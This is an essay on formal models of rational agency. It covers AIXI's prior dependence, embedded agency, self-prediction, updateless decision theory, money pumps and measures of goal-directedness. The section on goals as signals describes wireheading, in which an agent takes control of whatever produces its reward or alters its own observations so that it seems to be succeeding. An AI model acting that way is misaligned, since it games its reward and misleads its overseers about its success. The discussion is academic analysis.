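AIXI gets the highest expected reward, averaged over environments using its own prior, because Hutter defined it that way. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound on that measure. Leike and Hutter showed that the scores depend heavily on the choice of universal Turing machine. If we score agents using one machine and give AIXI a dogmatic prior based on another, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any agent could.

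Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. A computable environment can lead up to that point, then give the first policy the maximum reward forever and the second none. The second policy therefore does worse in at least one environment.

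An alternative standard is that an agent should eventually do as well as one that knew the true environment from the start. No agent can do this at every late step in every computable environment. Some can do so on average over time, but AIXI can't, because it may stop exploring too soon. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp succeeds by exploring more, including through actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can meet the standard by falling into a trap, since no agent in the trap could do better.

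Requiring machines to be natural does little to defend AIXI if "natural" means that the machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other using a short extra program. With ε at 0.2, the dogmatic machine needs at most three extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the ordinary machine needs only a short program to imitate the dogmatic one if the policy is simple. We would also still have to choose the reference machine.

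A better defence is that no agent with one life can test everything, so it has to rely on its starting assumptions to judge which risks are worth taking. Someone who thinks all wild mushrooms are deadly won't eat one to check, so people depend on a prior too. AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes, even with a bad prior. But accepting this defence means giving up the idea of AIXI as a neutral standard of rationality, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory.

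### Playing a game from outside

To apply the equation exactly, AIXI would have to know what every program outputs, including programs that run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which programs eventually stop. AIXI can be approximated, but *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. Approximations also share AIXI's problem with priors. According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), some priors stop AIXItl, a computable version with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

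AIXI is also outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects it only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy is acting in the real world. She is part of the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same kind of stuff. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but people are in Emmy's position.

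Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI handles one problem, learning by ruling out hypotheses, while Emmy has to solve others that are "different in kind". They don't mind that nobody can run AIXI, because they support studying impractical models to understand something that practical systems also do.

For each difference between AIXI and a person, we can ask whether unlimited computing power would remove it. If it would, AIXI idealises people as a physicist idealises a sledge by ignoring friction. If the difference would remain, the model has the wrong form, at least for questions about that part of human life. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) separates the problems similarly by asking how an agent inside the world should act if it had no limits on computation.

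### Where goals come from and how they change

AIXI receives its goal as a stream of numbers. Anna gets no such number when she arrives dry. She has to work out for herself what she wants, and her wants come from her body, her upbringing and her own reflection. None of AIXI theory, Bayesian decision theory or praxeology explains where goals come from. This limits their scope, but it is harmless when we only want to know what follows from a given goal.

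Treating the goal as a signal is a more serious problem. An agent that wants high numbers has a reason to take control of whatever produces them. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, discusses this as "wireheading", along with agents that alter their own observations so that they seem to be succeeding. People do deceive themselves, and some take drugs that act on the brain's reward system. But a father who wants his daughter to be safe wouldn't be satisfied by a machine that made him believe she was.

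In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's reward signal with a utility function that depends on its whole history of actions and observations. They need this function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a tiny difference to utility. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t and 0 for never pressing it. Whichever step it chooses, pressing the button one step later would be better.

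This version of AIXI can have many more goals, but they still concern only what it does and observes. A woman who plants an oak for her great-grandchildren wants them to enjoy its shade, which she will never see. If we gave AIXI a utility function that rewarded observing healthy oak saplings, it might behave as she does most of the time. But its goal would be to observe the saplings, not to give anyone shade, however much computing power it had. A utility function over observations therefore has the wrong form to describe her desire, though this may not matter for predicting how many trees she plants.

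AIXI's utility function also never changes, whereas people come to like pears less, lose their faith or give up on becoming violinists. Naudé mentions that an artificial agent might likewise drop a goal after failing to reach it because its model of the world was wrong, and reports that nobody knows how to program such flexibility well. The utility function could include the change, for example by rewarding violin practice until the age of 30 and gardening afterwards, but an agent with this goal would start preparing for the garden in its twenties. Someone who unexpectedly loses interest in the violin makes no such preparations, and if she had foreseen the change she might have tried to prevent it. More calculation wouldn't remove this difference, so fixed goals are an error of form in a model of a whole life, though they are a reasonable idealisation over the few minutes of an experiment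 on budgets.

### Limited computation and uncertainty about logic

Unlike people, AIXI has unlimited time and memory. If this were the only difference, AIXI would describe what people approach as they think longer and more carefully. That seems right for some purposes. For example, an ideal Bayesian already knows the prime factors of 82,717, and a person with a calculator can find them in a few minutes.

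The economist's usual way of adding limits is to charge for thinking. Naudé gives a formula in which an agent chooses its probabilities for each option so as to maximise

(1 − β) × expected utility − β × D,

where β is between 0 and 1 and D measures how far those probabilities are from what the agent would have done without thinking. Suppose a person pulls each lever half the time by default, the left lever is worth 0.3 and the right is worth 0.2. If β is 0.1, she will pull left about 71% of the time. This is because the best probabilities are proportional to the exponential of nine times the utility, as in the formula for noisy choice that AI researchers use. When the default is an even split, charging for thinking therefore can't explain Allais's pattern of choices any better than that formula can.

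Uncertainty about logic is harder to treat as a mere shortage of time. A Bayesian agent gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so AIXI would never wonder whether a conjecture was true if a program could settle it. A mathematician has to decide which conjecture to work on, how much to trust it before she has a proof, and when to give up. We can't model this by giving her a Bayesian prior over mathematics and updating it as she proves theorems. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory, so her prior wouldn't contain any correct hypothesis. Her beliefs could swing back and forth forever as she proved more. Yet human mathematicians don't seem to find this kind of uncertainty especially difficult. Garrabrant and colleagues developed "logical induction" as one attempt to describe good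 reasoning here. It requires an agent to avoid only those losing bets that someone could find by fairly quick calculation.

Defenders of AIXI can reply that its approximations treat the results of hard calculations as if they were random. A predictor that could run only short and simple programs might fail to compute the digits of π and give each possible next digit a probability of one in ten. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell the predictor whether to spend the next hour computing π or doing something else. Wyeth, who calls himself an AIXI enthusiast, no longer believes that AIXI theory can directly address such questions, because AIXI would never need a calculator or a notepad. He still thinks that studying approximations may help. Unlimited computation is therefore a fair idealisation when we ask what evidence supports, but it removes the question of how a person should think in the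 time she has.

### A body that the world can alter

Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. If the robot reasoned like AIXI, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. AIXI predicts what its environment will do but plans its own actions, and the maxima in Hutter's equation assume that it will carry out those plans. A person who knows she can't stop after one drink can predict her own behaviour and stay out of the bar.

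AIXI could still look after a body in some cases. If a falling rock would destroy its camera and cut off its rewards, AIXI would move, because under some of its hypotheses standing there leads to a blank screen and no reward ever again. Wyeth replies similarly to Nate Soares's example of a box that destroys its prizes if it detects that an agent's computer is heating up from too much calculation. An approximation of AIXI that controlled its own calculations could learn from experience that some of them lead to heat and lost prizes. AIXI fails in the radiation case because the damage changes which action it performs.

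The obvious repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else. Critics had generally assumed this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied "joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff's method to its actions, observations and rewards as a single sequence. AIXI is too complicated for any of its own hypotheses to describe exactly, and joint AIXI may have the same problem. They therefore put no restrictions on the sequence of actions.

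Suppose an environment returns each action as the reward, so the agent gets 1 for outputting 1 and 0 for outputting 0. A person would soon notice the pattern. But Wyeth and Hutter proved that, for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Under ordinary AIXI's prior, this probability can't fall below a fixed positive number, because one short program predicts every reward.

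They also proved a positive result about Solomonoff's probabilities, which add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale the probabilities at each step to add up to 1, the predictor eventually becomes almost certain of each next observation and reward in any environment that involves no chance, whatever the agent does. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments with chance.

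Only uncomputable sequences of actions can cause this failure in joint AIXI, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether its own policy would ever produce one, so the failure doesn't prove that joint AIXI would behave badly. This supports the approach of Wyeth's series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations*, which turns informal complaints about AIXI into theorems to see how many hold. He expects that many of the faults can be repaired or won't arise in practice.

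An agent that predicts itself faces new difficulties, though. Suppose it must choose between a 5-dollar and a 10-dollar note and already knows that it will take the 5. To calculate the expected value of taking the 10, it has to condition on an event with probability zero, which means dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe an odder case, in which an agent acts on what it can prove about its own choices. It may prove that taking the 5 yields 5 dollars and taking the 10 yields nothing, and so take the 5. The claim about the 10 is then logically true, because an "if" statement about something that never happens is automatically true. AIXI avoids these problems because its action comes from outside the environment, so it can always calculate what a different action would lead to.

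Wyeth's own proposal, "self-reflective AIXI", predicts its later actions and plans only one step at a time. It never gives any finite history a probability of zero, so the division by zero can't occur, and the cleaning robot could learn to avoid the radiation. However, it may not trust itself enough. In one example, an agent wants to get to another island and can swim well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.9, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. The agent will jump only if it is more than 90% sure that it will then choose to swim, and if it never jumps, it never finds out whether it would. Wyeth tried to prove that enough trust in itself would make such an agent nearly optimal, but he has since marked the theorem as broken.

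People also have to balance planning against predicting their own lapses, and they sometimes lean too far towards one or the other. Alcohol or a blow to the head would impair even a person with unlimited computing power, so AIXI has the wrong form for describing agents whose bodies the world can alter.

### Other agents of equal power

AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so if two AIXIs meet, neither has the other among its hypotheses. They lack what game theorists call a "grain of truth", which an agent has if it gives some positive probability to the way the others really behave. If two agents instead try to simulate each other, each simulation contains another, and neither finishes.

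*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves this with "reflective oracles". An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computer can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probability that a program gives a certain output, even when the program consults the same oracle. Such a program could create a paradox by asking what it is about to output and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in such cases.

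With this device, agents can include each other among their hypotheses. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, which makes it explore more than AIXI does. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, they come as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

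Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combined reflective oracles with self-prediction. Each agent has beliefs about "universes" that include its own policy as well as its environment. Its own actions can then be evidence about other agents. If two agents run similar programs, one short program can describe much of both, so a prior that favours short programs also favours universes with similar agents.

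This changes what counts as a good choice. Suppose two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate, with the following payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other copy does, so an agent that treats its choice as separate from the other's will defect. Let p be the agent's probability that the other copy will make the same choice. The expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p, for defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above 5/7. Exact copies would both cooperate and get 3 each, instead of the 1 each they would get if both defected.

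Meulemans and colleagues think that this way of reasoning, known as evidential decision theory, is rational for agents who are part of the world. Its critics answer that cooperating doesn't make the other copy cooperate, so an agent that cooperates gives up money just to get evidence that the other copy will too. The mathematics of self-prediction doesn't settle that dispute, but it does show that we can define agents with unlimited computing power that understand their equals. AIXI's inability to do so therefore comes from its particular form, not from being an idealisation.

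The repaired agents still differ greatly from people. They can reason through infinitely many levels of "I think that she thinks that I think", whereas most people presumably stop after a few. That difference is an idealisation, since more computing power would narrow it. But people also judge who resembles them from accents, promises and shared friends. These judgements can be wrong, so people may cooperate with someone whose decision is unrelated to theirs.

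## Should the model describe single choices or whole policies?

Exact copies of an agent that face the same decision will choose alike, so we can ask which rule they should all follow instead of what any one of them should do. The same question arises for a single person who faces a decision twice without knowing it.

Evaluating single choices usually leads to the same answer as evaluating whole policies. We can find Anna's best policy for the umbrella by working out the best action for each forecast and listing the results. This works because she knows which forecast she has heard, and because what happens to her after a cloudy forecast doesn't depend on what she would have done after a rainy one. If either condition fails, the actions that look best one at a time may not form the best policy.

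### The absent-minded driver

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded man driving home along a road with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he has to stay at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

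He can't follow the policy of passing the first exit and taking the second, because a policy has to treat identical observations alike. Always exiting is worth 0 and never exiting is worth 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected utility is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, which gives him 4/3. Before he sets off, that is clearly the best plan.

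Now suppose he reaches an exit and thinks again. On every trip he reaches the first exit, and on two trips in three he also reaches the second. Of all the exits he reaches, three in five are therefore first exits, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first one. If he continues with probability q here and at any later exit, he expects

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − q) + q) = (8 + 6q − 9q²)/5.

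The best q is 1/3, which gives 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 gives 1.6. He therefore seems to have a reason to abandon his plan, even though he has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would reach an exit. If he had set off intending to continue with probability 1/3, his expected utility would have been only 1.

The calculation uses the new rule to work out what will happen next, but the old rule to work out where the driver is. A driver who continues a third of the time reaches the second exit on only a third of his trips, so he should give a probability of 3/4 to being at the first. If he corrects this and recalculates, the best q becomes 1/2, and further corrections bring it to 4/9. His beliefs then match his rule, but the rule's expected payoff at the start of the journey is only about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

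Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver controls only the exit in front of him. He should assume that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does now. He is then at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. Continuing gives him an expected payoff of 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, or 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 overall. Exiting gives him 2/5 × 4, which is also 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

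This removes the conflict, but it doesn't always lead to the best plan. Suppose the first exit is now worth 1, the second 0, and passing both 4. The driver should never exit. But if he is in the habit of always exiting, then when he reaches an exit, he knows it must be the first, and he expects to take the second if he gets there. Exiting now is worth 1 and continuing is worth 0, so he exits. Each choice is reasonable given the other, yet he ends up with 1 instead of 4. If he compared whole policies at the start, he would choose never to exit.

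### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies this approach to every decision. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(outcome of following π in w),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w and P contains her probabilities before she observed anything. She then does whatever the policy prescribes for what she has observed. Her observations still affect her actions, because the policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, but she never recalculates which policy is best. The absent-minded driver continues with probability 2/3.

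The theory has more surprising implications when other people respond to an agent's policy. In a well-known example, a stranger who can reliably predict what you would do tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for 100 euros. If it lands heads, he gives you 10,000 euros, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 euros on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. So under the theory, you should pay if the coin lands tails.

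Critics object that you now know the coin landed tails, so you will get nothing for your 100 euros, and the 10,000 belongs to a possibility that didn't happen. Defenders answer that people who would pay do better on average, and that anyone who could have signed a binding contract before the toss would have done so, although you didn't sign one. In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researchers Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton mention Brian Hedden's "time-slice" view of rationality, which supports the critics. On this view, you before the toss and you after it are effectively separate decision-makers. The earlier one should bind the later one if she can, but if she doesn't, the later one has no duty to carry out her plan.

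The case of the absent-minded driver can't settle this dispute, because he never learns anything that his plan would require him to ignore. Defenders of choosing whole policies are persuasive about which habits to form, or how to design a machine that others can predict. Their advice is much harder to accept after the coin has landed. It also depends heavily on the probabilities the agent began with. If she had thought she was equally likely to meet a stranger who rewards people for refusing, paying would have lost its advantage.

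In updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a policy instead of a single action, but the theory still evaluates policies using probabilities and utilities. A more radical proposal would describe the agent only by her policy and leave out her beliefs and desires. Whether we can do that depends partly on whether a good policy already implies them.

### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved an important result about this in the 1940s. Poole and Mackworth's version of the umbrella problem illustrates it. We calculate the value of each policy on a dry day and on a wet day, without assuming how likely rain is. The table gives these values for five of the eight policies.

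| When Anna takes the umbrella | Average utility if it stays dry | Average utility if it rains | Best policy if the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 0 | below 0.16 |
| Rainy forecast | 92 | 42 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| Cloudy or rainy forecast | 76 | 59.5 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| Always | 20 | 70 | above 0.84 |
| Cloudy forecast only | 84 | 17.5 | (never best) |

Taking the umbrella only when the forecast is cloudy is worse in both kinds of weather than taking it only when the forecast is rainy. Statisticians say the second policy dominates the first. The three policies missing from the table are dominated too. They all involve taking the umbrella after a sunny forecast but not after every forecast. Each of the four undominated policies is best for some probability of rain.

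Wald's theorem generalises this. We start with the loss from each action in each state (the utility with its sign reversed) and the probability of each observation in each state. Suppose there are finitely many states, the agent can choose between policies at random, and the set of average losses she can achieve is closed and bounded. Then every undominated policy minimises expected loss for some prior (the probabilities assigned to the states before any observation). Conversely, a policy is undominated if it is best for a prior that gives every state positive probability. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some undominated policies may only be limits of policies that are best for a prior.

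The theorem therefore lets us infer beliefs of a sort from good policies, but only because we supplied the desires, including how bad it is to get wet. It also gives only a range for those beliefs. If Anna takes the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy, her prior for rain could be anything from 0.16 to 0.48.

DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that people often read too much into such theorems. To avoid dominated policies, an agent has to behave as if she had some prior and utility function, but she doesn't have to use them to decide, and no particular prior is required. The prior that fits her choices afterwards may have nothing to do with what she consciously believes. For example, she could use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to work out which plans are permissible given a range of probabilities, then pick any of those plans.

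Suppose Anna will say only that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8. Throughout this range, never taking the umbrella is worse than taking it when the forecast is rainy, and always taking it is worse than taking it when the forecast is cloudy or rainy. That leaves the two middle policies in the table, which she compares in the worst case, where the probability of rain is 0.8. Taking the umbrella only after a rainy forecast is then worth 52, and taking it after a cloudy or rainy one is worth 62.8, so she picks the second policy. An observer could explain her choice perfectly by giving her a prior of 0.6, even though she never held that prior.

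We need some other principle to argue that she should have had a precise prior, or that it should have been 0.3. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. A method's good record doesn't remove the need for such principles, because we have to judge whether what made the method work before will do so again.

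### Money pumps and what they predict

Wald took utilities as given, whereas money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent must have them. In these arguments, an agent who breaks one of the axioms of expected utility theory is offered a series of trades. She finds each trade acceptable, but together they leave her certain to lose something. For example, the person who paid three pence to get her own banana back had preferences that broke the transitivity axiom.

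A similar argument supports completeness. Suppose Anna has no preference between a week in Lisbon and a new bicycle, and adding 10 euros to the holiday doesn't change this. She starts with the holiday and 10 euros. She can swap them for the bicycle, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then swap the bicycle for the holiday alone, losing 10 euros. But she can avoid this by looking at more than one choice at a time. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that she could refuse any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then keep the bicycle without having to rank it against the holiday.

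Some AI researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a simple version of this argument for systems roughly as capable as people. According to the argument, developers will work hard to make such systems competent, and a competent system won't let others exploit it. It will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility. Bales thinks every step of the argument fails, but that we can learn from how it fails.

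One problem is that nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. The agent gets a lower risk of C for its penny, so the trade isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish. Bales gives the example of a system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

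It is also doubtful that competent systems will avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like those of the university committee that compared lecturers in pairs. To exploit such a cycle, someone must know about it and be able to offer the right trades. Even an agent with consistent preferences can lose money to a fraudster, or to someone who understands the stock market better. Bales suggests that developers might do more good by putting effort into teaching a system about finance than into making its preferences consistent.

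Consistency can even look harmful by a system's own preferences. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is helping to train its successor. To remove the cycle, it might have to make the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C. Because the original system prefers C to A, it would regard this as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales also objects that we would learn nothing from the conclusion, because we can describe any behaviour as maximising some expected utility. To predict anything, we have to restrict the utilities and probabilities that a system could have, perhaps by studying how developers train it or by assuming that its goals are simple. Bales therefore defends the weaker claim that competition and training will push AI systems towards consistency, especially in the situations where exploitation is most likely. This seems plausible,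 but most of what we would want to predict then depends on which goals the systems have, which we can't learn from money pumps.

### Leaving out the goals

If we can always invent a utility function that reproduces an agent's policy, we might as well describe the policy and leave out the utility function. Then we don't have to guess what is going on inside the agent, and some people are easier to describe this way. For example, "she never lies" is a simple policy. To express it as a goal, we would need a utility function that picks out her own lies from everything else in the history of the world, and gives her no reason to tell one lie now to avoid telling two later.

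The main disadvantage of describing whole policies is size. Two yes-or-no decisions about a possible fire already allowed 1,024 policies, and nobody could write down a chess player's move for every position. But if we know that she wants to win and plays well, we can say a lot about what she will do in positions that neither she nor we have seen. Her goal compresses her policy by replacing a very long description with a short one.

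A short description of a policy can predict choices in new situations, as a description of a goal can, but the two may predict different choices. Suppose Anna has always taken her umbrella when the forecast was rainy and left it behind otherwise. Today the forecast is rainy, but she is driving from her own garage to a covered car park. The simplest policy that fits her record is to take the umbrella whenever the forecast is rainy, which predicts that she will take it today. The simplest goal that fits is to stay dry without carrying more than necessary, which predicts that she will leave it at home. For someone who acts from habit, the policy would probably give the better prediction.

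The assumption that an agent has simple goals and beliefs leads to predictions, and it can be right or wrong. It may often be best to combine the two descriptions. We can predict what Ben will do this week from his habit, but if he keeps arriving at the office with an umbrella he didn't need, we may be able to predict next year's habit from his dislike of carrying it. Richens and Everitt's results also suggest that the two descriptions converge for very competent agents, because a policy that succeeds in enough different environments already implies a model of the world.

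### Agents and devices

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how much a goal helps us predict behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system: as a "device", which is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an "agent", which has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to something when this helps us predict its behaviour.

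A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as either. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a device in one sense, because it can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. But describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, which is much longer than "it wants to win at Go".

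To turn this into a probability, Orseau and colleagues first treat the two kinds of description as equally likely. They then calculate the probability of the observed behaviour under a weighted mixture of devices (D) and under a weighted mixture of agents (G). The probability that the system is an agent is G / (D + G).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and what was in front of them. The table compares the two descriptions for four of the routes.

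| Route | Better description | How many times more probable it made the route |
|---|---|---|
| Round in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | agent | about 98,000 |
| 100 random steps | device | about 12 |

An agent can be inefficient and still count as an agent. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a simple device would have been unlikely to get there even by a roundabout route. On another route, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description fitted this route better at first, but the agent description fitted far better once the researchers allowed agents to change their goals occasionally.

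When the triangle moved in random steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Neither description predicted its moves well, so the figure means only that the device description was less bad. The result also depends on the list of goals. If the triangle had been circling to guard something and the list had included guarding, the method might have classified it as an agent.

### How goal-directed is a mouse?

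MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that is zero when a goal predicts no better than chance. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It smells where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is, they proceed as follows:

1. They suppose that the mouse wants cheese, and use the formula for noisy choice to predict what it will do at each level of reliability β.
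2. They pick the β that predicts its behaviour best. Here the best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
3. They take the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does, which is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50.
4. They subtract the figure for random guessing, log 0.5, or about −0.69.

The result is 0.19. A mouse scores 0 if it moves at random or if its movements can't affect whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative. The measure therefore treats a chess player who always finds the best move and one who always finds the worst as equally goal-directed.

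When we don't know the goal, we can try a class of utility functions and take the highest score. If the class included every utility function over the mouse's own actions, any deterministic policy would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing utilities that depend on something else, such as where the mouse ends up.

They tried the measure on a small grid where a program had to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The best policy's score for the official goal then fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they allowed any goal that depended on the program's position, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the program always headed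 for the nearest target squares and its behaviour was still strong evidence of a narrower goal.

However, this measure tests how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the agent normally meets, while the main claim made for goals is that they predict behaviour in new ones. The taxi driver's reshaped rewards would score as well as his real ones, and would predict his behaviour wrongly only when the police closed the airport road. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from those that merely fit the observed behaviour. They also note that the scores depend on which variables we look at, so a low score may mean only that we have missed what the agent cares about.

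Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or later. The same movements fit all these goals. If there are two mice, one may run away from the cheese as a bluff, and to recognise the bluff we would need to know what that mouse believes about the other. They argue that calculating such beliefs about beliefs quickly becomes impractical.

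These are real difficulties, but the conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues already called their definition relative, and MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as the evidence that certain variables provide. We have to choose the goal, the alternative description and the set of situations ourselves, but once we have, which description predicts better is an objective matter.

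Researchers have since tried to separate an agent's goals from its abilities. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. They infer those capabilities from its performance on parts of a task, then compare its result on the whole task with what those capabilities would allow. For example, a model that can measure carefully but takes only one measurement when it needs an accurate estimate is less goal-directed than one that takes many. This method avoids concluding that a model lacks goal-directedness just because it failed, but it assumes that the researchers know which abilities the whole task requires.

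*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing predictions in new situations. The researchers changed the layout of a grid without making the task harder, and checked whether a language-model agent behaved the same way. They also looked inside the model for representations that might explain its behaviour. A maze and its mirror image are equally difficult, so an agent that only wants to reach the exit should do equally well in both. If it doesn't, its goal and general skill aren't enough to predict what it will do, and we have to describe part of its policy as well.
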